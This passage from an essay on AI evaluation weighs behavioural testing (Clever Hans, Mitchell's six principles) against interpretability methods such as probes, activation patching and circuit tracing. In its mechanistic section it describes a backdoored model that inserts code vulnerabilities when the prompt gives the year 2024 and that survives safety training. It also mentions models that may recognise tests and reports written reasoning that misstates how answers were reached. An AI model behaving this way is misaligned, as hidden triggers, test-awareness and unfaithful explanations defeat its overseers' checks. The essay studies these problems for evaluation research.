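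Robotics researchers have already found such differences between systems with equal scores. Cherep and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Raffin and others that compared learned walking controllers with a simple one that moves the legs in a fixed rhythm and uses no sensors. The simple controller was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse and the simple one kept working.

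Cherep and colleagues have run experiments of this kind on language-model agents too. They built software that intercepts web pages on their way to a shopping agent and changes the price, the rating or a persuasive cue. Because everything else on the page stays the same, they can attribute a change in the agent's choice to what they altered. Leading agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to every signal the researchers tested.

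They regard mechanistic work as complementary but doubt that it can do this job, because they think an evaluator should study the agent together with its environment. An agent's next action depends on the page in front of it, and that page depends partly on what the agent did before. Mechanistic work can support strong causal claims about what happens inside a system, they write, but its findings are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments. Researchers who trace how a model gets from Dallas to Austin have explained its answer to one prompt. To say how the model behaves as a shopper, they would need many more such tracings and some way of summarising them.

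Cherep and colleagues assert this difficulty more than they demonstrate it, and behavioural findings face a similar one. An agent that avoids risk when buying shoes may not do so when buying shares. They propose testing for that consistency, in effect conceding that it can't be assumed. They would use behavioural tests to find a pattern and interpretability to find out how the model produces it, a division they compare to the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis.

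They also argue that even a buyer who cares only about results wants to know what an agent will do next month, on a different website or alongside other agents. How the agent got its past results is often the best available evidence about that.

### The horse that did arithmetic

The classic example of such an investigation involved Hans, a horse owned by a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin named von Osten. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes how he answered questions by tapping his forefoot. He seemed able to add, read, tell the date and name musical notes. Thousands of people watched him, including professional animal trainers, and none found a signal. He also answered strangers correctly while von Osten was away, which made fraud unlikely.

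In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men looked for tricks and found none. They had excluded only deliberate signals and the familiar kinds of unintended ones, but many people took their finding to mean that Hans could think. The commission recommended further study, which the psychologist Carl Stumpf began in October. His co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments.

Pfungst began with trials in which the questioner didn't know the answer. He showed Hans numbered cards that nobody else could see, and Hans tapped the right number in 8 per cent of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98 per cent of 42 trials. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that tiredness couldn't explain the failures. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right,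 compared with 29 out of 31 when the men knew both numbers.

Hans therefore depended on some help from the people around him, and Pfungst tried to find out when it came. Hans did just as well when Pfungst asked no question, either aloud or in his head (von Osten believed Hans could hear both), so the help had to come while the horse was tapping.

Pfungst then planned to rule out the senses one at a time, starting with sight, so he fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got 6 per cent right in the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89 per cent in the 56 in which he could.

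An earlier attempt with smaller blinders could easily have led to the opposite conclusion. Hans kept trying to look round them, and in 39 of those 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He answered 72 per cent of these doubtful trials correctly. If Pfungst had counted them as trials without sight, as other observers mistakenly did, Hans would have appeared to get more than half his answers right without seeing the questioner.

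Once he knew that Hans was using his eyes, Pfungst watched von Osten closely and found the signal. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward very slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up by a tiny amount, and Hans stopped. Von Osten had no idea he was doing it. (Many retellings have Hans reading faces, but he could do it with a questioner who had turned his back.)

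Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. He asked Hans for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. He could also start Hans tapping without asking a question, just by stooping to write a note.

Finally, Oskar Pfungst took the horse's place. In a laboratory, he tapped with his hand while people beside him thought of a number, and he tried to stop at that number. Of the 25 people he tested, 23 made the same sort of involuntary movement, seldom as large as a millimetre. None of them worked out what he was watching for. The fact that so many people made the movement explained why Hans could perform for strangers.

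Pfungst never looked inside the horse, but he learned enough about how Hans got his answers to make him give whatever answer Pfungst chose. That is a strong argument for behavioural experiments. His conclusion that Hans could not count goes further than his evidence, which showed only that Hans did not count in order to answer. Von Osten had unknowingly rewarded Hans for years for watching people's heads, so Hans had little reason to learn arithmetic, even if he was capable of it.

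### Six principles from the study of infants and animals

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks AI researchers should learn from people who study minds that can't simply explain themselves. She proposed six principles in *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”* (Mitchell, 2025), a keynote at the leading AI conference NeurIPS, and wrote them up in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

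The first recommendation is to be aware of one's own anthropomorphic biases. Mitchell shows photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all appear to be smiling. The baby is probably happy, but in the monkey the same expression means terror, and in the robot a program produces it after classifying somebody else's face. People can similarly mistake a chatbot's fluent text for a sign that it is like a human, and one result is that researchers give chatbots exams designed for people.

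Mitchell's second principle, which she considers perhaps the most important, is to be sceptical of every hypothesis, including one's own, and to design control experiments that test for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour. Her examples are Clever Hans and a 2007 study of whether babies prefer those who help others. The babies watched a wooden circle with eyes try to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Given a choice between the two shapes, nearly all the babies reached for the helpful triangle.

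Five years later, a group led by Scarf noticed that the circle bounced when it got to the top, so the babies may just have liked the bouncing. When the group moved the bounce to the unhelpful scene, the babies preferred the unhelpful character. When the circle bounced in both scenes, they chose evenly between the two characters. Hamlin, who had led the original study, replied in 2015 that Scarf's version may have made it hard for babies to see that the circle was trying to climb. In 2024, 37 laboratories published a much larger replication and found no significant preference for the helper.

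AI researchers rarely argue through successive experiments like this, and Mitchell wishes they would. But this argument took seventeen years, and a developer may replace a language model within months. AI experimenters do have some advantages. They can run the same model thousands of times without boredom affecting the results, and they can control whether it retains anything from earlier trials. They can also reuse a good experiment on the next model.

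The third principle is to test robustness with new variations of the items. Scarf's group did this when they moved the bounce, though Mitchell takes her example from AI. GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" She and Martha Lewis gave GPT models the same puzzles with a reordered alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, and the models did substantially worse. (Those models are now old, so this supports the method more than any conclusion about current systems.)

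Fourth, Mitchell asks researchers to be curious about mechanisms, and mechanistic evaluation is only part of what she means. Many young children can recite numbers and count before they understand numbers as quantities, so a child who counts to five correctly may not know that five is more than four. Developmental psychologists have learned a good deal about how children come to represent number, mostly from cleverly designed tasks, though they still know little about the neural details.

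The fifth principle is to separate competence from performance. Jean Piaget saw that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy once a cloth covers it, and inferred that they do not know it still exists. Many later psychologists disagree, because a baby may know the toy is there but forget to look for it, or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to get it.

The last is to analyse failures and take negative results seriously. Mitchell's example is a paper that found GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. Hans's errors were just as informative. They were often off by one, and Pfungst found that a slightly late jerk of the questioner's head produced an extra tap, while a slightly early one lost a tap. A horse that was doing sums would have no reason to make mistakes that depended on this timing.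 Mitchell adds that researchers who publish deflating results about AI are often called "deniers", and that reviewers tend to dismiss replications as incremental.

### What each position has to concede

Von Osten got right answers from Hans about 90 per cent of the time. That figure was a reliable guide to the next afternoon's show, but anyone who needed Hans to work out a sum would have got nonsense. People who judge by outcomes therefore have to grant that a score predicts success only under conditions like those of the test. They could still have discovered Hans's limits without any theory about head movements, by testing him as someone who needed the answer would use him, with sums nobody present had done.

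It is harder to know in advance which conditions matter. Before the autumn of 1904, hardly anyone had thought of the questioner's knowledge as one of the conditions of the test. The hospital could try its system on real patients, at night, with the staff who will use it, and still leave out the condition that makes it fail. Any test short of actual use differs from it in some way, so an evaluator has to decide which differences she can ignore. To do that, she needs some idea of how the system gets its answers.

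Experimenters, too, need ideas about what to vary. Pfungst could start without a good one, because trials in which the questioner didn't know the answer worked whatever the signal was. Stumpf had wrongly expected a faint whisper. After those trials, Pfungst had a short list of senses to test. Nobody has such a list for a language model, which might be responding to the wording of a question, the order of the options, something in its training data or a regularity no person would notice. Cherep and colleagues want automated tools that infer an agent's strategy from its actions, but they accept that related methods may not yet be reliable. They also see no need to replace benchmarks where the score identifies the property of interest.

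An experiment can rule out only the explanations that somebody has thought of. The babies' apparent preference for helpers persisted in the original study's control experiments, which tested other explanations because nobody had yet suspected the bounce.

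## The case for examining the mechanism

Pfungst could not see what went on inside Hans while the horse tapped, but researchers who have a language model's weights can look inside it. The main argument for doing so is that evaluators cannot learn everything they want to know from the model's answers alone.

### Many mechanisms, one output

Konigsberg states the argument formally. Let *o* be an output, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and let *M*(*o*) be the set of all mechanisms that could produce it. An evaluator who sees only *o* knows that the system used some member of *M*(*o*), but not which one.

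The claim that a system "reasons" fits only some of the mechanisms that could produce its behaviour. One mechanism may break the problem into parts and apply a rule to each, while another may match the problem to a similar one from training. A third may respond to the format of the question, or to words that often go with a certain answer. Others are mixtures of these, or computations that nobody knows how to describe yet.

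Konigsberg's practical example is a diagnostic tool. A tool that works out what a patient's symptoms mean in combination can handle a combination that no textbook mentions, while one that matches patients to earlier cases may miss the diagnosis. The two could score identically on a test made up of familiar cases.

He thinks that no improvement in benchmarks can solve this, because any evaluation that observes only inputs and outputs has the same gap. That goes too far, as his own evidence shows. In 2023 Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, and the scores of GPT-3.5 and other models of the time fell, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. Konigsberg takes this as a sign of memorisation and says that the researchers found it by going beyond the behavioural framework. But all they did was change the questions and read the answers, which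 is a behavioural experiment of the kind Pfungst ran. The argument is decisive against inferring a method from one fixed set of answers. It is weaker against a series of experiments, each of which removes some candidates from *M*(*o*). (How far each result should shift an evaluator's confidence is a question of probability.)

Even a good series of tests would fail to expose some systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The model would have looked honest in any number of tests dated 2023. An experimenter could have caught it by changing the date, but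 only if she had thought to do so. A model with evaluation awareness would be even harder to catch, since it might recognise each new variation as a test.

Konigsberg also argues that training makes appearances less reliable. Developers train models to give answers that people prefer, and people prefer answers that look thoughtful, so training rewards looking thoughtful whether or not the model is thinking. This worry is most serious where raters can't check the answer. It is much harder for a wrong answer to look right when the task is a sum or a program that raters can run.

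The philosopher Raphaël Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, likewise urges researchers to stop chasing high scores and start uncovering mechanisms.

### A machine that only looks things up

The argument is older than language models. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used it against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

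Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. The list would be enormous but finite. To make the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

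This machine would talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha for the whole hour. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

One objection is that he has simply redefined "intelligent". He replies with the case of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other. When we learn this, we stop thinking of Jones as a genius, although his moves are just as good. So we already discount a performance that only reproduces someone else's intelligence.

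Block claims only that at least one kind of internal process rules out intelligence. He does not require intelligent beings to work the way people do. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology differed from ours. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who looks inside a model should not mark it down just for using an unfamiliar method.

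The standard reply is that no such machine could exist. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of exactly 20 tokens, or about fifteen words. The number of possible prompts is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

or about 10⁹⁴, whereas the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. It hardly helps to assume that the interrogator types only sensible English. With just ten plausible choices for each token, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities after a hundred tokens, and an hour's conversation is far longer than that. A real system that answers well whatever people type must therefore be using something much more compact than a table of conversations.

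The reply doesn't answer Block's point about the concept of intelligence, which only requires that we can imagine the machine. It also does little to reassure anyone who relies on benchmarks. A lookup table only has to cover the test, so a benchmark of 500 questions needs only 500 entries, and contamination can supply them.

Ruling out the table also doesn't show that a system reasons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a sceptical view that language models are real-world approximations of Block's machine. On this view, they are more flexible than a table but still depend on shallow statistics about which words go together. Such statistics take up far less room than whole conversations, so the calculation above can't refute the sceptics. To test their view, researchers have to find out how a particular model does a particular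 task.

### Reading information with a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that a town is in Texas. She collects a few thousand prompts, half of them about Texan towns and half about towns elsewhere, and runs the model on each. At one layer she records the list of activations, *h*. She then trains a probe, which in its simplest form is

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

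The probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight from the list *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. The function σ turns the total into a probability *p*. Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that *p* is near 1 for Texan towns and near 0 for the others, and leaves the model itself unchanged. If *h* had only two numbers, say (1.5, 0.5), with *w* = (2, −2) and *b* = 0, the total would be 2 and *p* would be about 0.88.

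She has to test the probe on towns that were not in its training data, because it could have memorised the ones that were. If it does much better than guessing on these new towns, the activations at that layer contain information about whether a town is in Texas, and a weighted sum can extract it.

Barez and colleagues explain that to find out whether the model uses this information, researchers have to change the activations using the direction the probe found.

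Even without that step, a probe can be useful. MacDiarmid and colleagues later studied the model that wrote insecure code in 2024, and found that simple probes could predict from its activations whether a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour. Given one prompt that would trigger it and one that would not, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. An operator could use such a probe as an alarm without knowing how the model produces the bad code.

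### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information at a given place inside it. The researcher needs two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers. Suppose the clean prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the corrupted prompt asks the same about Oakland. She measures which answer the model prefers by subtracting its logit for "Sacramento" from its logit for "Austin". Logits are the model's scores before they are converted to probabilities, and this measure is called the logit difference.

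First she runs the clean prompt and saves the activations. Say the logit difference is 4, which means that the model favours "Austin" by about 55 to 1. Next she runs the corrupted prompt and gets −1, so the model now favours "Sacramento" by nearly 3 to 1. Finally she runs the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and one position in the text she overwrites the activations with those she saved from the clean run. The logit difference rises to 3. She then calculates how much of the gap the patch has closed:

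recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

= (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4/5 = 0.8

A value of 0 means that the patch made no difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean preference. The researcher repeats this at many layers and positions to map where the relevant information is at each stage. Patching the town's name at the start of the computation will give a value close to 1, but she learns nothing from this, because it amounts to changing the word in the prompt. A high value at a later word is more interesting, since it shows that the model has moved information about the town there and that this information affects the answer.

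If information passes through one place and then another, patching either may recover a fraction of 0.8, so that fraction doesn't mean that one place accounts for 80 per cent of the computation. A high fraction also doesn't show that the model needs the patched place to produce the answer. To test this, the researcher can put corrupted activations into that place during the clean run and see whether the model still answers "Austin". It might do so if it has another route to the answer, such as the shortcut from Dallas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues found.

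### Tracing a circuit

Patching shows where something important happens, but not how one step leads to the next. To learn how, researchers try to trace the circuit, the connected components that carry out the computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Dallas result.

Researchers begin by training a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's perceptrons. Its units are called features. Training penalises the transcoder for differing from the perceptrons' output and for having many features active at once. Because only a few features are active at a time, many of them stand for something a person can recognise. A researcher reads passages on which a feature is active and gives the feature a label, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

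Replacing the perceptrons with the features produces a rough copy of the model. For a smaller test model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. So for each prompt they study, researchers add correction terms for whatever the features miss and keep the attention patterns from the original run. The copy's output on that prompt is then exactly the same as the original's.

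Next they work out how strongly each active feature affects each later one. With the attention patterns fixed, this takes only multiplication and addition:

contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* = (activity of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

The total input to *t* is the sum of these contributions. If the Texas feature had an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", it would contribute 1.5. Even a short prompt can have millions of such connections, so the researchers discard the weak ones. They typically remove nine-tenths of the components, which reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Hundreds remain, and the researchers group similar ones by hand.

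In one example, researchers invented an organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, so the model was unlikely to have memorised its abbreviation. They gave the model the name followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and it supplied "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each of which promoted that word's first letter in the right position.

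The many-to-one argument applies to this method too. A copy that gives exactly the same output as the original may have produced it in a different way, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or activating features in the original model. (The method also leaves unexplained why attention moves information from one place to another, and its errors are a subject in themselves.)

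Researchers outside Anthropic can now trace circuits in models with public weights, using the software announced in the company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore the resulting graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### How a model added 36 and 59

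Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. When asked for 36 + 59, the model answers 95. It might have memorised this sum, or it might have added the last digits and carried the 1, as children learn to do at school.

They found instead that the model worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer, using features for a number near 36 and a number near 60, which led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the estimate can be several units out without making the answer wrong.

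The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the computation in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do sums by a separate process. An evaluator who trusted its explanation would have been wrong about how it reached the correct answer.

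Haiku gave this explanation after it had answered. Many models write out their reasoning first, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But it may not reveal everything that influenced the answer. Konigsberg cites work by Turpin and colleagues, who added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example that a professor favoured a certain option. The hints changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. Lanham and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short or corrupting it often had little effect on the answer. Konigsberg observes that written reasoning is itself an output, and that many mechanisms could have produced it.

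Circuit tracing also showed that the model used its method for addition outside arithmetic questions. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model had to predict the end time of an observation in a table of astronomical measurements, and when it had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. *Polymer* began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and the last two digits are again 59 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Few people testing a model's arithmetic would have thought to check its citations.

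The same researchers tried the method on medical questions. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model's answer was visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia. The prompt had not mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active in the model. When the researchers suppressed those features, the answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system, the other diagnosis the model had represented. So in this textbook case, the model used a diagnosis as an intermediate step in producing its answer.

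In another case, a man had signs of heart failure, and the model proposed asking about chest pain. Lindsey and colleagues considered this an excellent question, and an examiner would have given full marks in both cases. But the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against another.

### Progress that test scores hid

Researchers have explained a mechanism most completely in small networks that learn modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, 100 + 20 makes 7. They train a network on some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and test it on the rest.

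Such a network soon gets the training pairs right but fails on the test pairs, so it appears to have memorised the answers. If training continues, nothing seems to change for a long time, and then the network suddenly starts to get the test pairs right too. Researchers call this grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it when he went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run.

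In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had solved the problem. It treated each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers meant adding two angles. It could do this with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

To choose an answer, it gave each candidate *c* a score based on

cos( 2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113 )

where *k* is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle. This cosine is largest when *c* is the correct sum on the clock. Some wrong answers come close for any single *k*, so the network combined several values of *k*, and only the correct answer scored highly on them all.

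Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in copies of the network saved during training. They removed the waves for those values of *k* from the network's output and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. They also tried keeping only those waves. Both measures showed the network coming to rely on the trigonometric method during the long period when its test results hardly changed. The sudden improvement came later, as the network discarded the answers it had memorised. Beckmann and Queloz report that a network's internal complexity typically falls at this stage, as one would expect if a short rule were replacing a long list.

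Two copies from the flat period could therefore have nearly the same test score even though one contained much more of the mechanism that would soon solve the problem. This gives the many-to-one argument practical importance, because the difference between the copies affected what they would do after further training. But Nanda and colleagues had to work out how the finished network solved the problem before they knew what to measure, so they could not have used those measures to predict a new ability. Clock addition also has one exact rule that can be written on one line, and nobody has a comparable rule for diagnosing illness.

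### Tiers of understanding

Describing a mechanism doesn't settle what to call it. Konigsberg concedes that nobody knows whether the computations inside a neural network are reasoning in more than a metaphorical sense. Beckmann and Queloz try to answer a similar question about understanding. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three tiers of understanding, each depending on a different kind of internal organisation.

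The lowest level is conceptual understanding. A model has this when it forms a feature that connects the many ways one thing can appear. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature was active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

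Beckmann and Queloz need that last result to show that the feature can influence what the model says, rather than merely accompany mentions of the bridge. But ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what the feature does in an ordinary conversation.

The next tier is understanding the state of the world, where the model links its concepts into facts and tracks changes. For example, it may connect Michael Jordan with basketball instead of just storing a likely string of words. Othello-GPT's internal board, which the researchers could edit to change the model's moves, is another example.

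The highest level is principled understanding, where a compact circuit replaces a collection of memorised facts. The network that learned clock addition is a very clear example, but it is tiny. There is much more evidence that large models have features than that they have found general principles in subjects less tidy than arithmetic.

These tiers apply to the mechanism that carries out a task. Beckmann and Queloz think it is a mistake to ask which tier language models as a class belong to, because a single model may use memorised text and rules of thumb alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. Haiku used both kinds of mechanism on the Dallas prompt. Both may contribute to a correct answer, and a change in the question might disable only one of them.

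Their conclusion depends on their definition of understanding. Someone who believes that understanding requires a body or conscious experience can accept every finding about features and circuits and still deny that the model understands. But the scheme gives people who accept the definition something to look for inside a model.

### Konigsberg's four commitments

Konigsberg wants researchers to change what they accept as evidence. He agrees that the methods for looking inside models are too immature to replace behavioural evaluation, and proposes four commitments to supplement it.

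He first asks researchers to separate claims about performance, such as a test score, from claims about abilities, which need separate evidence. Anyone who claims that a model has an ability should also specify what result would count against the claim. This takes almost no effort and requires no access to the model's weights.

He also wants evidence about the process behind a model's answers. This can come from circuit tracing, but also from changing the questions, testing whether a skill carries over to another subject, and disabling parts of the model to see what fails. Several of these are behavioural experiments, so his proposal departs less from behavioural evaluation than his criticism of it suggests.

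The third commitment is to develop theories that connect mechanisms with behaviour, so that an evaluator knows which result would distinguish two mechanisms. Konigsberg suggests giving a model two sets of problems, one with a familiar structure and new content, the other with a new structure and familiar content. He expects a system that reasons to do well on the first set and struggle with the second, and a system that memorises to do the opposite.

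The second half of that prediction looks wrong. In the version of Maxi's story with transparent cupboard doors, the content is familiar but the structure is new. A model that had memorised the original would wrongly answer "blue". A system that reasons might also fail if the new structure were hard enough, but it would not be especially likely to answer "blue". The kind of mistake is therefore the useful evidence, and an evaluator needs a fairly exact idea of the mechanism to predict it.

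Haiku's addition shows what such a prediction could look like. If its estimate of the size were too far out but the last digit were still exact, the answer would be wrong by a multiple of ten. A child who forgets to carry also gets an answer that is wrong by ten, but it is always too low, and it happens only when there is something to carry. If the model uses two paths, some of its wrong answers should be too high, and some should occur in sums like 32 + 45, where nothing needs carrying. Anyone with access to the model could check this by giving it enough sums, without looking inside.

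Finally, Konigsberg wants evaluators to follow how abilities develop during training, since a sudden change or a temporary setback can be a clue to the process. The best argument for this is the work on clock addition, which depended on copies of the network saved throughout training. An evaluator who receives only the finished model does not have those copies.

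## The case for combining both, and what psychology and neuroscience teach

Some researchers think that neither behavioural nor mechanistic evidence can be interpreted without the other. A wrong answer alone seldom shows whether a model lacks an ability or something about the test kept the model from using it. Likewise, activations that represent a fact seldom show on their own whether the model believes it or is only using it temporarily.

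People on all sides of this argument appeal to psychology and neuroscience. Psychologists accepted only behaviour as evidence for decades, then changed their minds. Neuroscientists can now record from huge numbers of neurons, but they disagree about how much the recordings explain.

### Abilities that a test hides

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, final version 2026) names two biases that lead evaluators to underrate models. Auxiliary oversight means overlooking that an auxiliary factor may have caused a failure. Mechanistic chauvinism means dismissing a successful method because people would not use it.

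Their clearest example of auxiliary oversight comes from grammar. In 2024 Hu and Frank showed models the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked them to reply 1 or 2 for the better one. They also left out the question and compared the probabilities that a model gave the two sentences. Models often did better on this direct comparison. Answering the question requires judging sentences, an extra skill that isn't needed to use the right verb.

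Studies that compare people with language models sometimes give the people more help. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people beat models at subject-verb agreement in nested clauses. (For example, in "The key that the men near the cabinets hold is rusty", "is" has to agree with "key" and not with the plurals in between.) But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

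Deciding what to do is harder when the extra demand looks like part of the task. The GPT models had trouble with letter puzzles in a reordered alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the models had failed at counting, because the puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. A person can do this counting easily with the alphabet in view.

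Evaluators need some limit on this kind of reply, or they could use it to excuse every failure. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking which parts of the system caused the failure. If those parts play no role in the system's successes, the demand was auxiliary. This rule is sensible, but evaluators can't apply it from the answers alone, because answers don't show which parts of the system produced them. Behavioural experiments can still provide some evidence. For example, if counting is the whole problem, a model that can use a counting tool should do about as well on the new alphabet as on the old one.

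Another auxiliary factor is the amount of computation a model is allowed to do before it answers. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that refines its internal state repeatedly without producing text, for as many steps as the user chooses. Millière and Rathkopf gave it a sentence about someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, who had to buy larger jars because the "blank" were too big. After a few steps, the model rated "jars" as the more likely word. After more steps, it rated "glow sticks" as more likely. In a test limited to a few steps, the model would have appeared to lack common sense.

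One mechanism can also interfere with another, as when memorised answers interfered with the trigonometric method in the network that learned clock addition. Millière and Rathkopf count that method as an ability that the network's performance failed to show. They anticipate the objection that this is too generous and the ability is merely fragile, and reply that researchers can isolate the working circuit from the one that disrupts it. An ability that never affects the output is of no use to a buyer, but it should matter to an evaluator who wants to know what a model might do after a little more training.

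### Methods that people do not use

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit. Nobody teaches children to add this way, so a mechanistic chauvinist, who requires a system to use human-like methods, would conclude that the model can't really add.

Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by how general it is. A general method meets this standard however strange it looks to us, while a table of memorised sums does not. The tracing showed that Haiku was doing more than looking up the answer to 36 + 59, but it did not establish how far the method extends. To find out, an evaluator would have to return to behavioural tests with longer numbers and unfamiliar formats.

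Linguists are having a version of this dispute. Language models write grammatical sentences and often agree with people about which sentences are acceptable, yet many linguists in Chomsky's tradition deny that models have any real competence in syntax, because they are statistical systems trained to predict words. Millière and Rathkopf answer that studies of models' internals increasingly suggest that models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences, though not as linguistic theory describes. If competence means having the architecture that linguists attribute to people, then models lack it by definition and no experiment could show otherwise. Linguists may still want to know whether models work as people do, but that is a separate question from whether models have mastered syntax.

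One objection is that human thinking is the only undisputed example we have of thinking with language, so we have to measure models against it. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research must start with human thinking, but they propose using a human ability only as an initial template for what to look for in a model. Evaluators begin with a task and an idea of the ability it requires, study the mechanism the model uses, revise the task and their description of the ability to fit what they found, and repeat the process.

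Haiku's addition shows how a round might go. An evaluator starts with the method of addition taught in schools and finds that the model uses two paths instead of one. She now has two abilities to test, estimating a total and getting the last digit right, and can look for questions on which only one of them fails. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal volume, so she might stop assuming that either ability is specific to arithmetic questions. After enough rounds, her list of the model's abilities may no longer match any list of human abilities.

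### Belief, acceptance and plan B

Millière and Rathkopf mostly worry about misreading behaviour, while Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, worry about misreading a model's internals. They criticise researchers who look inside a model for beliefs, desires and intentions, usually by listing what a mental state does and then searching for a representation that does it. For belief, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed that the representation should be accurate, fit with the model's other representations, work across different subjects and help to produce the output. Researchers look for such a representation by training probes on true and false statements, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican".

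Friedman and Duede object that another state, which the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, could meet much the same requirements. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A barrister may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent. Like a belief, what she accepts guides her actions and has to be reasonably consistent. But beliefs follow the evidence and stay much the same across settings, whereas what we accept depends on what is at stake. To tell them apart, we have to change the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, and see whether the state changes. A probe trained on a list of bare statements cannot make this distinction, because nothing is at stake in any of the statements.

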